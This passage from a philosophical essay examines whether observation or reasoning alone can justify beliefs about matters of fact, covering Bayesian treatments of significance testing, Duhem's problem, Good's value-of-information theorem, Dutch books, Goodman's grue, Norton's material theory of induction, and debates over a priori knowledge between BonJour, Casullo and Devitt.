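Researchers in psychology and medicine often use significance tests, which seem to depend on the fallacious form. A researcher assumes a *null hypothesis*, such as that a treatment has no effect. She calculates the *p-value*, the probability of results at least as extreme as hers if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is small, usually below 5 percent, she rejects the null hypothesis. The psychologist Jacob Cohen, following Pollard and Richardson, parodied this reasoning with the following argument. If a person is an American, he is probably not a member of Congress. This person is a member of Congress. Therefore, he is probably not an American.

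Widaman (2023), in *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing*, replies that the critics have put the "probably" in the wrong place. He argues that researchers derive a definite prediction from a hypothesis but are uncertain whether the data bear it out. In his version of the example, every member of Congress is an American, this person is probably not an American because his passport looks forged, and he is therefore probably not a member of Congress. This reasoning is correct. It is Wagner's limit with a equal to 1, so if we are 90 percent sure that the man isn't American, our credence that he is in Congress can be at most 10 percent.

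But significance tests don't seem to work this way. A researcher who finds a difference between two groups usually has no doubt that she found it. A p-value of 1 percent means that such a difference would be rare if the treatment did nothing. The "probably" therefore belongs in the if-then premise, where Cohen put it, rather than in the report of what she observed.

Widaman concedes much of this. He says that a test gives the probability of the data under the hypothesis, not the probability of the hypothesis, and that it can mislead when the null hypothesis was very likely to begin with. For example, a positive result on the home COVID-19 test would meet the usual standard for rejecting the hypothesis that a person is healthy, but where infection is rare, that person may still be more likely to be healthy than ill. Widaman ultimately defends rejecting a hypothesis "in favor of an acceptable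 alternative" when the hypothesis makes the data very improbable. This is often sensible, but only because there is an acceptable alternative.

### Dividing the blame between a theory and its assumptions

Duhem's problem is that a failed prediction counts against a theory and its auxiliary assumptions together, and logic alone can't determine which of them are false. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, works out how much a Bayesian would lower the probability of each in a real case.

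Astronomers had observed that the moon was gradually speeding up in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and his colleagues considered it a triumph. In 1853 Adams, who had earlier worked on Neptune, found that Laplace's explanation was "essentially incomplete", and with the mathematics corrected the theory no longer gave the observed figure. The observations had not changed, but they now counted against Newton's theory instead of for it. Yet astronomers treated the failure as a minor embarrassment, so they seem to have been counting the successes and ignoring the failures.

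Dorling argues that they were being reasonable. The argument involves Newton's theory, T, and the auxiliary assumption, A, that nothing was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Astronomers used the Earth's rotation as their clock, so if the tides were slowing it, the moon would seem to speed up. Together, T and A ruled out the observed acceleration, E.

Dorling estimates that a typical astronomer of the time would have given T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, and he treats the two as independent. If A was false, some poorly understood influence was at work, and he gives it 1 chance in 20 of producing an effect in the right direction and of about the right size, whether or not T was true. If A was true and T was false, some rival to Newton's theory had to explain the acceleration. But most of the serious rivals implied no acceleration of this kind either. Dorling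 assigns only about 2 percent of the credence in rivals to those that would produce one, and again gives those 1 chance in 20 of getting the amount right, which makes 1 in 1,000. The rest is multiplication:

| | Prior | Likelihood of E | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 1/1,000 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
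| T and A both false | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The probability of T falls from 0.9 to 0.897, and that of A falls from 0.6 to 0.003. The result therefore counts almost entirely against A, the assumption about the Earth's rotation, and the tides do slow that rotation.

Dorling shows that T is protected mainly by its rivals' failure to explain the acceleration, rather than by starting out more probable than A. Even if T starts at 0.6 and A at 0.9, T falls only to 0.56, while A falls to 0.067. On Dorling's figures, an astronomer who began with T at 0.9 and A at 0.99 would end with T at 0.75. If every rival had explained the acceleration as well as an unknown influence on the Earth would, that astronomer would have ended with T at about 0.08.

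Dorling thinks the social sciences are often in that position. Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall in the long run under capitalism, but they rose. Nearly all the rival theories led people to expect a rise, so Marx's followers couldn't reasonably blame the failure on some unexpected outside influence. Defenders of Newton's theory also became unable to explain the irregularity in Mercury's orbit that way. Costa points out that general relativity made the irregularity highly probable without any adjustable quantities, while astronomers' observations had made an unseen planet near the sun a poor explanation.

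Critics object that this approach only moves Duhem's problem to the choice of probabilities, because the Bayesian has no rule for choosing the ones that determine which hypothesis to blame. Dorling admits that his figures are guesses about how astronomers would have bet, but replies that the conclusion survives large changes in the priors, as the examples above show. This is a good answer for the priors, but the conclusion also depends on the estimate that only 2 percent of the credence in rivals belonged to theories that would account for the observed result. To make that estimate, someone has to work out what each rival implies and guess at rivals nobody has thought of. The calculation shows that the astronomers could have been reasonable and which of their beliefs would have made them so, but not whether those beliefs were right.

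### Finding fault without a rival

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who uses Bayesian methods himself, says he finds out all the time that a model is wrong before he has another to replace it. It is hard to see how he could do this if evidence is always comparative. He fits a model to some data, then checks whether the data look like what the model would produce. One way to do this is a *posterior predictive check*, in which a statistician uses the fitted model to simulate many new data sets and compares them with the real one. If the real data differ from almost all the simulations in some important respect, something is wrong with the model.

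Gelman and the political scientist Gary King once fitted a model of American state legislatures. They assumed that redrawing the electoral districts had the same effect everywhere. If so, a graph of results before and after would show parallel lines for the states that had redrawn their districts and those that hadn't. When they plotted the data, one line was much steeper than the other. They saw from the graph that the model made no sense, and only then thought of a better one.

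Sober's coin example is simpler. If someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times, every exact sequence of heads and tails has the same tiny probability. But suppose she gets 500 heads followed by 500 tails. That sequence switches between heads and tails only once, whereas simulations of a fair coin would nearly always produce between 450 and 550 switches. She could conclude that these weren't ordinary tosses of a fair coin, even if she had no idea what had happened instead.

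A Bayesian can reply by asking why she counted switches. Every sequence is extraordinary in some respect, since any jumble of heads and tails perfectly matches one particular list of 1,000 results, and almost no simulation would match that list. Nobody thinks this matters. The number of switches matters because we can easily imagine ways of getting very few, such as somebody swapping one trick coin for another halfway through. On this view, the check works because the theory has rivals, even if nobody has written them down. Costa's account of elimination requires such rivals too.

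This seems to explain why some discrepancies are worth noticing and others aren't, but it doesn't make the checks unnecessary. Suppose a statistician compares only two models, which she thought equally probable, and the data are 10,000 times as probable under one as under the other. She will end up 99.99 percent confident in the better model, even if both are badly wrong. She can't discover this from the comparison, because she gave no credence to the possibility that both were wrong, but a predictive check might reveal it.

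She could reserve some credence for a model nobody has thought of yet, as Dorling did for unknown rivals to Newton. But she can't calculate how probable the data are under a model she can't describe, so she would have to guess. If the better of her two models then fails a check badly, she has good reason to raise her credence in an unknown model and start looking for one. How far she should raise it depends on how plausible she finds it that a better model exists and would produce data like hers.

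## Why should observation have authority, and can observation alone show it?

If the results of a large mask trial were free, the doctor and the physicist would both want to read them before deciding whether to wear a mask. This seems too obvious to need a reason, but in 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked for one. He was criticising the view that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells his example of a racehorse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given that fact and many others. On that view both figures are correct, so Ayer asked why anyone should bet on the basis of the second.

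The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that free information never lowers the expected utility of a choice. A *utility* is a number representing how much someone values an outcome, and an act's *expected utility* is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a proof in the 1920s, in a note published long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a version in 1931.

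### Good's theorem

Suppose the doctor has a credence of 0.6 in a hypothesis H. She must act either as if H is true or as if it is false, and all she cares about is being right. A free test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether H is true or false. Each cell below gives the probability that the test has a certain result and that a certain act turns out to be right:

| | Test favours H | Test favours not-H | Total |
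|---|---|---|---|
| Act as if H is true | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Act as if H is false | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The first cell, for example, is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Without the test, the doctor has to stick to one row, so she can be right at most 60 percent of the time. With the test, she can choose the better cell in each column, acting as if H is true when the test favours H and as if it is false otherwise. She is then right 0.48 + 0.32 = 80 percent of the time.

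The general proof does the same thing with more rows and columns. For each act a and each possible result e, let g(a, e) be the sum, over all the hypotheses, of

P(hypothesis) × P(e | hypothesis) × (utility of a if the hypothesis is true)

After seeing e, a Bayesian chooses the act with the highest expected utility by her new credences. By Bayes' theorem, that expected utility is the largest g(a, e) in the column, divided by P(e). Beforehand, she expects to see e with probability P(e), so the two factors cancel, and:

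Value of choosing now = the largest row total, max over a of Σ g(a, e)

Value of looking first = the sum of the column maxima, Σ of max over a of g(a, e)

Let a* be the act she would choose now. In every column, the largest entry is at least as large as the entry for a*. When we add up the columns, the value of looking first is therefore at least as large as the value of a*. Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes in *Don't Look Now*. If a government can set the best tax rates for each state separately, it must raise incomes at least as much as it would with the best single set of rates for the whole country.

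The two values are equal when the same act is best whatever the result. If the doctor's credence in H had been 0.9, a contrary result would have lowered it only to 0.69. She would still have acted as if H were true, and would have been right 90 percent of the time with or without the test. Another version of the theorem applies to people who have no decision to make. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits Graham Oddie with a proof that gathering evidence never makes a person's credences less accurate in expectation.

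The words "in expectation" matter because true information can mislead. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 units of utility to her, and going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is raining. She would stay in, since going out is worth 7 on average. Then she learns that it isn't raining, goes out, and gets 6 units because it is windy, when without the information she would have stayed in and got 8. Beforehand, though, the chance to find out whether it was raining raised her expected utility from 8 to about 9.3.

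### When looking does not pay

Good's proof is valid, so any exception to his conclusion must break one of his assumptions. He assumed that looking doesn't change anything the choice depends on. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a less drastic case. A reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography would be foolish to look up the villain first, even for free, because knowing would spoil the novel.

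Good also assumed that people should maximise expected utility, which conflicts with some plausible preferences. Pettigrew describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Once they know that the drawn ball isn't yellow, both choices come down to red against black, so whichever colour they then prefer, they will reverse one of their original choices. When facing that choice, they would pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2022) discusses a similar conflict for people whose credences are ranges rather than single numbers.

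The theorem also fails in *evidential decision theory*, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. Skyrms's example is a variation on Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you also to take a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theorists take only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. If the predictor offers them a look inside first, they will refuse, because they know that after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and that people who take both usually find the opaque box empty.

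Ahmed and Salow's exception involves an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position on either side. She can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, so before looking she wants neither. If the hand is at 53, her glance narrows the position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. Likewise, she buys the bet on odd and loses whenever the hand is at an even position. She can work all this out beforehand, so she should not look, even for free.

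This example requires that she can't tell exactly what her glance has taught her. If she knew that it had left only 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, she could infer that the hand was at 53. Good's proof requires the possible pieces of evidence to form a *partition*, which means that exactly one of them is true in each possible situation. Here they overlap. Philosophers disagree about whether people can always tell what their evidence is. But nobody reads the results of a mask trial with this kind of uncertainty about what they have learned, and none of these exceptions gives the doctor a reason to leave the results unread.

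Good's theorem also extends to cases that a defender of the strong claim may not welcome. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved it for experiences that make a claim more probable without making it certain. Skyrms showed that it holds without any assumption about what causes the change in belief, provided that the person trusts the change in advance. This means, for example, that her current credence in a claim, on the supposition that her credence in it will end up at 0.75, has to be 0.75. He mentions that the change might come from thinking about a subject, without any observation.

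If the doctor trusts the physicist's argument in this way, she has the same reason to hear him out as she has to read a trial. She may distrust it because clever people can argue others into false beliefs, and she may think this happens more often than trials mislead. That would be a good reason to give arguments less weight than trials, which is the modest claim, but not to ignore arguments altogether.

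### Why nobody can plan to be convinced

Although the doctor should expect to make better choices after looking, she can't expect to become more confident in H on average. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an essayist on rationality, calls this *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. H is true either together with E or without it, so:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

In the example, the test has a 56 percent chance of favouring H, which would raise the doctor's credence to 0.857, and a 44 percent chance of counting against it, which would lower her credence to 0.273. The average, weighted by those chances, is the 0.6 she started with. She gains from the test because either result would move her credence further from 0.5, where she is most likely to choose wrongly.

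Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. They took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches try to seem virtuous. If she was afraid in prison, they concluded she was guilty, and if she wasn't, they said she was putting on a bold front. The accusers could have been right about only one inference in each pair, because if a good life makes it more likely that a woman is a witch, a bad life has to make it less likely.

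Under the rule, people can still sometimes predict which way their credences will move. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, give an example that can be restated with a coin. Someone begins with equal credence that the coin is fair and that it has some unknown bias, with every degree of bias equally likely. She tosses five heads in a row, which raises her credence in the second hypothesis to 84 percent. She now gives the next toss an 80 percent chance of landing heads, which would raise that credence to 90 percent. A tail would lower it to 60 percent. The small chance of a large fall exactly balances the likely small rise.

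Metodiev and colleagues argue that someone who has fully specified her hypotheses and what each predicts should not change her credences merely because she contemplates what she might observe. This seems to support the strong claim, but they add that if reflection does give her reason to change her credences, her original specification must have been faulty or incomplete. Doctors and physicists ordinarily work with such specifications, so the result does not rule out their learning something by thinking.

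### Will people with different priors come to agree?

Observation has authority partly because people who start out disagreeing often come to agree when they see the same results. Suppose one person starts with a credence of 60 percent in a hypothesis H and another with 1 percent, and both accept that a test of H is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not H is true. They run it ten times independently, and it favours H eight times. Each favourable result multiplies the odds on H by 4 and each unfavourable one divides them by 4, so the ten results together multiply the odds by 4 to the sixth power, or 4,096. The first person's credence rises above 99.9 percent and the second's to about 98 percent.

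David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. Suppose two people agree on which patterns of observations have zero probability. Then each should be certain that, as they continue to observe the same things, their predictions of future observations will become arbitrarily close.

The theorem puts no limit on how many observations agreement may take, since for any number of them, someone could have started with a prior extreme enough to resist them. It also applies only to people's predictions of what they will observe, and people can agree on those while disagreeing completely about what explains the observations. Suppose the second person also starts at 60 percent but believes somebody has switched the labels on the test, so it is wrong 80 percent of the time. After the same ten results, the first person is almost certain that H is true and the second that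 it is false. Yet both give a probability of about 80 percent that the next result will favour H. More results from this test will drive them further apart, and to settle the matter they would have to find out whether the labels were switched.

The certainty in the theorem is only each person's own, calculated from her prior. The theorem shows that someone who reasons this way will expect observation to bring agreement, but we would need a reason to trust the priors and rules she uses to show that she is right to expect it.

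### What justifies the rules of probability?

Under the rules of probability, a claim that must be true gets a credence of 1, and no claim gets a credence below 0. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Philosophers have offered several reasons why a rational person's credences should obey these rules.

Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti appealed to betting. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a bet on a claim pays a dollar if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, and a person considers it fair to buy or sell the bet at a price equal to her credence in the claim. Suppose also that she considers a set of bets fair if she considers each of them fair. Let A and B be claims that can't both be true, and let her credences in A, B and "A or B" be a, b and c.

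If c is less than a + b, a bookmaker can sell her a bet on A for a dollars and a bet on B for b dollars, and buy a bet on "A or B" from her for c dollars. If either A or B is true, she collects a dollar on that bet and pays out a dollar on the third. If neither is true, nobody pays anything. Her winnings and payments cancel in every case, so she loses the difference in price, a + b − c. If c is greater than a + b, the bookmaker does the reverse and she loses c − a − b.

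She can also lose by breaking the other rules. If her credence in something certain is only 0.9, she will sell a bet on it for 90 cents and be sure to pay out a dollar. If her credence is 1.1, she will pay $1.10 for a bet that returns a dollar. If her credence in a claim is below zero, she will pay someone to take a bet on it, and she will owe them more if the claim is true. A person who obeys all the rules can't be led into a guaranteed loss this way. By her own credences, each bet has an expected profit of zero, so the whole set does too, and a set of bets that lost money in every case would have a negative expected profit.

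An obvious objection is that she could refuse to bet. Defenders of the argument answer that the bets only reveal a fault in her opinions. Because a bet on A plus a bet on B always pays exactly what a bet on "A or B" pays, she has put two prices on the same thing. This seems right to me, but the argument also assumes that bets that are fair individually are also fair together, and someone who doubted the addition rule could doubt that too.

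In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox gave an argument that doesn't involve bets. He assumed that a degree of belief is a single number, that the number for "not A" depends only on the number for A, and that the number for "A and B" depends only on the number for A and the number for B given A. He also required that different ways of working out the same number give the same answer. With some technical assumptions, it follows that the numbers must obey the rules of probability, apart from a possible change of scale. People who think a degree of belief can be a range will reject his first assumption.

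James Joyce argued in 1998 that credences should be as close to the truth as possible. Suppose the doctor's credence that next year's trial will find fewer infections in the masked group is 0.6, and her credence that it won't is 0.5. We can measure her inaccuracy by counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, squaring the difference between each credence and that value, and adding the squares. She scores 0.41 if the trial finds fewer infections and 0.61 if it doesn't. Had her credences been 0.55 and 0.45, she would have scored 0.405 and 0.605, which is more accurate in both cases. Whenever someone's credences break the rules of probability, there are others that would be more accurate whatever happened, which is never true of credences that obey the rules.

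Joyce's argument depends on how we measure inaccuracy. If we add up the distances without squaring them, the doctor scores 0.9 or 1.1 with either pair of credences, so her incoherence makes her no less accurate. Supporters of the argument reject that measure as improper, but *Decreasing accuracy through learning* points out that, on the measures they prefer, learning something true often makes a person's beliefs less accurate.

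Joyce, Cox and the two inventors of the Dutch book all relied on argument rather than observation. Someone who trusts observation because Bayesians have shown how it should change our minds is therefore trusting fairly abstract reasoning. A defender of the strong claim already has to trust deduction, and she can say that the rules of probability, like those of logic, contain no information about masks or any other matter of fact. But the rules don't determine anyone's priors, and priors affect what people expect to happen.

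### Hume and grue

She might try to justify looking by its record instead. People who looked before acting have usually done better than people who didn't. But to conclude that they will go on doing better, she has to infer the future from the past, and in the eighteenth century David Hume asked what could justify such an inference. He observed that bread has always nourished us and we expect the next loaf to do so too, but, as with any prediction, our observations don't logically imply that it will. Nor can we argue that the future will keep resembling the past because it has so far, since that argument assumes its own conclusion.

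The same gap appears in Bayesian reasoning. Suppose three people watch someone turn over five cards, all red. The first thinks the cards come from an enormous pack in which every proportion of red cards was equally likely, so she puts the probability that the next card is red at 6/7. The second thinks the toss of a fair coin decided each card's colour, so he still says 1/2. The third thinks this is an ordinary shuffled pack, with 21 red cards left among 47, so she says 45 percent. Their answers differ even though they have all seen the same cards and applied the rules of probability correctly.

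Nelson Goodman gave the problem its most famous form in 1955. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. But "All emeralds are green" implies that an emerald first dug up in 2051 will be green, whereas "All emeralds are grue" implies that it will be blue.

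Under both hypotheses, the colours of the emeralds examined so far had a probability of 1. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, and millions more green emeralds before 2050 would not change it. If the odds start at a billion to one in favour of green, they will stay there. A reasonable person does start with something like those odds, and she may have an excellent reason to, but it can't be that the emeralds she has seen favour green over grue.

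Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is artificial. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise. Waiting until 2050 would refute the grue hypothesis, but not the one in which the date is 2060. However long people go on looking, there will be rival hypotheses that fit everything they have seen but make different predictions about what they will see next.

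### Norton's material theory

An empiricist can reply that in practice nobody reasons only from the colours of emeralds. John Norton, a philosopher of science, develops this reply in his *material theory of induction*. He summarises the theory in *small-e empiricism* (2026), which defends the view that only experience informs us of contingent facts. According to the theory, facts about the particular subject, rather than universal rules, justify each inference from what people have observed to what they haven't, and people learn these facts from experience.

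One of his older examples compares bismuth with wax. A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 degrees Celsius can infer that all bismuth does. If a few pieces of wax melt at 91 degrees, she can't infer that all wax does. The first inference is good because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature, whereas "wax" refers to many different mixtures. The form of the inference can't be what makes it good, because the inference about wax has the same form.

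This explains several cases. The three people with the cards could settle their disagreement by finding out about the pack. We expect emeralds to stay green because traces of chromium or vanadium colour them, and how those metals absorb light doesn't depend on when a miner finds the stone. An investment fund's record of steady payments supports a forecast of more payments only if the fund earns the money it pays out.

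Norton's theory also raises a problem for the doctor. Suppose a trial finds that masks prevented infections among the staff of one hospital last winter. To apply the result to her own patients, she needs to believe that the virus spreads among them in much the same way and that their masks will catch the same particles. The physicist used the same kinds of facts as premises. On Norton's theory, she can't rely on such facts to generalise from the trial and then dismiss them as mere theory when he argues from them.

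The usual objection to the material theory is that it leads to a regress. "Samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature" is a generalisation from samples. On Norton's account, some further fact must justify it, perhaps about how identical atoms bind together, and chemists learned that fact by induction too. The chain of facts must then go on forever, return to where it started, or stop at a fact that experience doesn't support.

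Norton replies that Hume's problem, in its standard forms, can't arise on his theory. The circle appears when someone uses a single general rule of induction to justify that same rule, and the material theory has no such rule. As for the regress, he thinks that the facts of a mature science support one another like the stones of an arch, and that scientists established them with the help of provisional assumptions, which they later confirmed or replaced. This describes the development of science well and removes the simplest version of the circle.

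Goodman's example still causes difficulty. Someone could believe that chromium absorbs light in one way before 2050 and in another way afterwards, and adjust the rest of her physics to match. Her beliefs would support one another as well as ours do, and they would fit every observation made so far. Norton says that rejecting inductive support is irrational, because being rational just is conforming to the standards of an inductive logic. But this person accepts inductive support. She draws different inferences from ours because the facts she takes to license them are different.

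Norton could answer that everyone has to start from some beliefs, and that she has no good reason to start from hers. Most people would agree, but the observations made so far can't count against her, because they fit her beliefs as well as ours. Laurence BonJour concludes that inferences beyond what we have observed need some a priori justification. An empiricist can avoid that conclusion by holding that we may keep the beliefs we start with until we have a reason to doubt them. The empiricist would then have to admit that some of our beliefs about unobserved matters of fact are reasonable even though no observation favours them over their rivals.

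## Can reasoning alone justify a belief about the world?

On Hume's account, we expect emeralds to stay green out of habit, because we have seen many green ones. He thought reasoning could not justify the expectation, and he based his argument on a division of everything people can investigate into two kinds, which philosophers call *Hume's fork*. We can discover *relations of ideas*, such as the fact that three times five is half of thirty, by thinking alone, and anyone who denies one contradicts herself. *Matters of fact* could have been otherwise without contradiction. "The sun will not rise tomorrow" makes as much sense as "The sun will rise tomorrow", and nobody could discover which is true just by thinking.

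Hume's best argument uses the example of Adam, who on his first day had no experience of the world. However well he reasoned, Adam could not have worked out from the clearness and fluidity of water that it would drown him. We can imagine any cause having a different effect without contradiction, so reasoning alone can't rule that effect out.

Hume's argument is a good one against proving matters of fact by thought. But the strong claim, that an argument should never change anyone's credence in a matter of fact, goes further. A person may have reason to think something unlikely without being able to prove it false. For example, the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue involves no contradiction, but a reasonable person gives it very little credence, and Hume's argument does not show that she has no reason to.

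### Kant and Euclid

Immanuel Kant thought that some knowledge belonged on neither side of Hume's fork. As the encyclopedia entry *Knowledge, A Priori* explains, he called a judgement analytic if the subject already contains the predicate, as "bachelor" contains "unmarried". He thought that "7 + 5 = 12" and "The straight line between two points is the shortest" were synthetic, since someone can think of adding seven and five without thinking of twelve. Yet he argued that we know both a priori, because they have to be true, and we can learn from experience only that something is so, not that it has to be.

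To explain how such *synthetic a priori* knowledge is possible, Kant proposed that the human mind supplies the framework of space, time and causation in which we experience anything. Someone who always wore blue glasses could know beforehand that the next thing she saw would look blue. Similarly, Kant argued, we can know beforehand that whatever we experience will obey geometry and have a cause.

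Kant's argument from necessity has a gap. *Knowledge, A Priori* points out that even if only thought can show that a claim *must* be true, experience might still show that it *is* true. Thinking can show us that Kant need not have been a philosopher, but we need evidence to know that he was one.

Kant's view of geometry ran into more trouble. Euclid's fifth postulate amounts to saying that, through any point not on a given straight line, there is exactly one line that never meets it. *Making Exceptions* (2021) uses the postulate to illustrate how empirical findings can override a priori grounds, which here came partly from visual imagination. Nineteenth-century mathematicians described consistent geometries in which the postulate fails, and Einstein used one in his theory of gravitation. In that theory, about half of the bending of starlight comes from the curvature of space near the sun,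 so the eclipse photographs of 1919 counted against Euclid's geometry as well as Newton's theory of gravity. Kant's principle that every event has a cause is also in doubt, since many physicists believe that some subatomic events are random.

A defender of Kant can give up certainty without giving up a priori justification. *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (2024) calls a priori justification *weak* if it uses no sensory evidence, and *strong* if it also leaves the belief immune to refutation by purely empirical considerations. Before Einstein, people may well have had weak a priori justification for Euclid's postulate. If so, thought alone gave them some support for a claim about physical space, and observation later outweighed it. This would fit the modest claim that arguments give some support but good observations can outweigh it, and would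 contradict the strong claim that arguments give no support at all for matters of fact.

### Truth by definition

The logical positivists, a group of philosophers and scientists centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, separated geometry into a mathematical part, which concerns what follows from a set of axioms, and a physical part, which concerns whether the axioms fit the space we live in. They thought only the mathematical part was a priori, and that it was a priori because it merely spelled out how people had decided to use words. BonJour (2005), in *A priori knowledge and justification, recent work on*, calls this position moderate empiricism.

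Ayer argued that observation cannot support arithmetic, because we let no observation count against it. Suppose I count what look like five pairs of shoes and find only nine shoes. I will conclude that I miscounted, or that somebody took a shoe while I was counting, but never that two times five isn't ten.

*Knowledge, A Priori* replies that Ayer considered only one odd result. If people kept counting nine shoes, and every check for miscounts and thieves found nothing, someone who still blamed miscounts would be ignoring her evidence. She might reasonably keep her arithmetic and conclude that shoes sometimes vanish, but she could no longer choose whatever explanation she liked.

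Quine made a more damaging objection in 1936. People can adopt only a finite number of conventions, but there are infinitely many truths of logic. To derive all those truths from the conventions, we have to apply general conventions to particular cases, which already requires logic. So even if some truths hold by definition, we still need to explain how we know what follows from the definitions. Casullo (2000), in *The Coherence of Empiricism*, observes that philosophers once rejected synthetic a priori knowledge because nobody could explain how we acquire it, but that we have no better explanation for the analytic kind.

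### Quine on analyticity

Quine later made a more famous attack on the idea of analytic truth itself. On the usual account, a sentence is analytic if replacing words with synonyms turns it into a truth of logic. "No bachelor is married" becomes "No unmarried man is married", which is true whatever "man" and "married" mean. Quine asked what makes two expressions synonyms. A dictionary doesn't make them so, because its author is reporting that people already use them the same way.

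One proposed test counts two expressions as synonyms if swapping them never makes a true sentence false. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" differ in meaning, but they apply to the same animals, so we can swap them safely in most sentences. We can tell them apart by using the word "necessarily", since creatures with hearts necessarily have hearts but don't necessarily have kidneys. Quine answered that we understand this use of "necessarily" only if we already understand "analytic", so the explanation is circular.

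Paul Grice and Peter Strawson replied in 1956 that people can draw a distinction they can't define. We don't believe a man who says his neighbour's three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, but if he says the child is an adult, we don't know what he means. That difference seems real, even if every attempt to define it is circular.

Quine's claim that people could revise any statement doesn't rule out a priori justification, though it looks like a more direct threat to it. People can have a priori justification for a sum that they later find to be wrong. *How Not to Reject the A Priori* likewise rejects the argument from the possibility of revision. According to Casullo's *Annotated Bibliography*, Hilary Putnam thought that Quine had failed to refute the analytic-synthetic distinction but had succeeded against a priori knowledge. But Putnam took an a priori truth to be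 one that it is always rational to believe, which is even more than strong a priori justification requires.

### BonJour's argument

BonJour defends a priori justification by asking what would be left without it. His argument, which Casullo reconstructs from BonJour's 1998 book *In Defense of Pure Reason*, has five steps:

1. Observation directly justifies only beliefs about particular things at particular times and places.
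2. People also have justified beliefs that go further, such as beliefs about tomorrow.
3. They reach these beliefs by inference, which relies on a principle connecting what they observed with what they conclude.
4. The principle goes beyond anything they have observed, so observation can't directly justify it. Justifying it indirectly would take another inference, which would rely on another principle.
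5. Therefore either some principle has a priori justification, or nobody has any justification for beliefs beyond direct observation.

Suppose the doctor reads that fewer masked than unmasked nurses fell ill last winter, and concludes that masks will protect nurses next winter. She relies on a principle such as "What protected people in these conditions will protect similar people in similar conditions". Nobody has yet observed whether this will hold next winter, and by Hume's reasoning, she can't use earlier cases to support it without assuming it or a similar principle.

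BonJour concludes that some principles are justified a priori by *rational insight*, the experience of apparently grasping that a claim must be true. Most people have something like this experience when they consider whether a surface could be red and green all over. He allows that an apparent insight can be mistaken, as Euclid's postulate suggests.

Casullo answers that rationalists face the same difficulty. If observing particular red and green things can't justify a general belief about colours, BonJour has to explain how thought can. BonJour says that in thought we grasp the properties themselves, redness and greenness, but Casullo finds only metaphorical accounts of this grasping. BonJour also gives no independent reason to think that apparent insights are usually true, and says that demanding one is refusing to take insight seriously. An empiricist could give the same reply to anyone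 who demanded a reason to trust empiricist standards for judging beliefs.

Casullo therefore thinks rationalists should look for empirical evidence that rational insight is reliable. They would first have to agree on what rational insight is. He lists five descriptions by its supporters, ranging from a direct insight into properties to an inclination to believe arising from understanding.

His objection weakens BonJour's case for rational insight more than it weakens the argument against empiricism. He suggests that an empiricist could deny step 4 and say that some experiences directly justify general principles, as when a child burns her hand once and concludes that fire burns. But the burn also fits the principle that fire burns until 2050 and cools afterwards, so the empiricist would need something beyond the burn to explain why it justifies one principle and not the other.

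### Devitt's reply

Michael Devitt holds that no justification is a priori and that this does not lead to scepticism. In his view, which develops Quine's, our beliefs form a web that is tested as a whole against experience, and logic is part of the web. Devitt and Roberts (2023) propose in *Changing Our Logic* that people could learn empirically that one rule of inference is better than another, by observing that it leads them more reliably from true premises to true conclusions. They reject rational insight because its supporters never explain what it is, beyond saying that it is not empirical.

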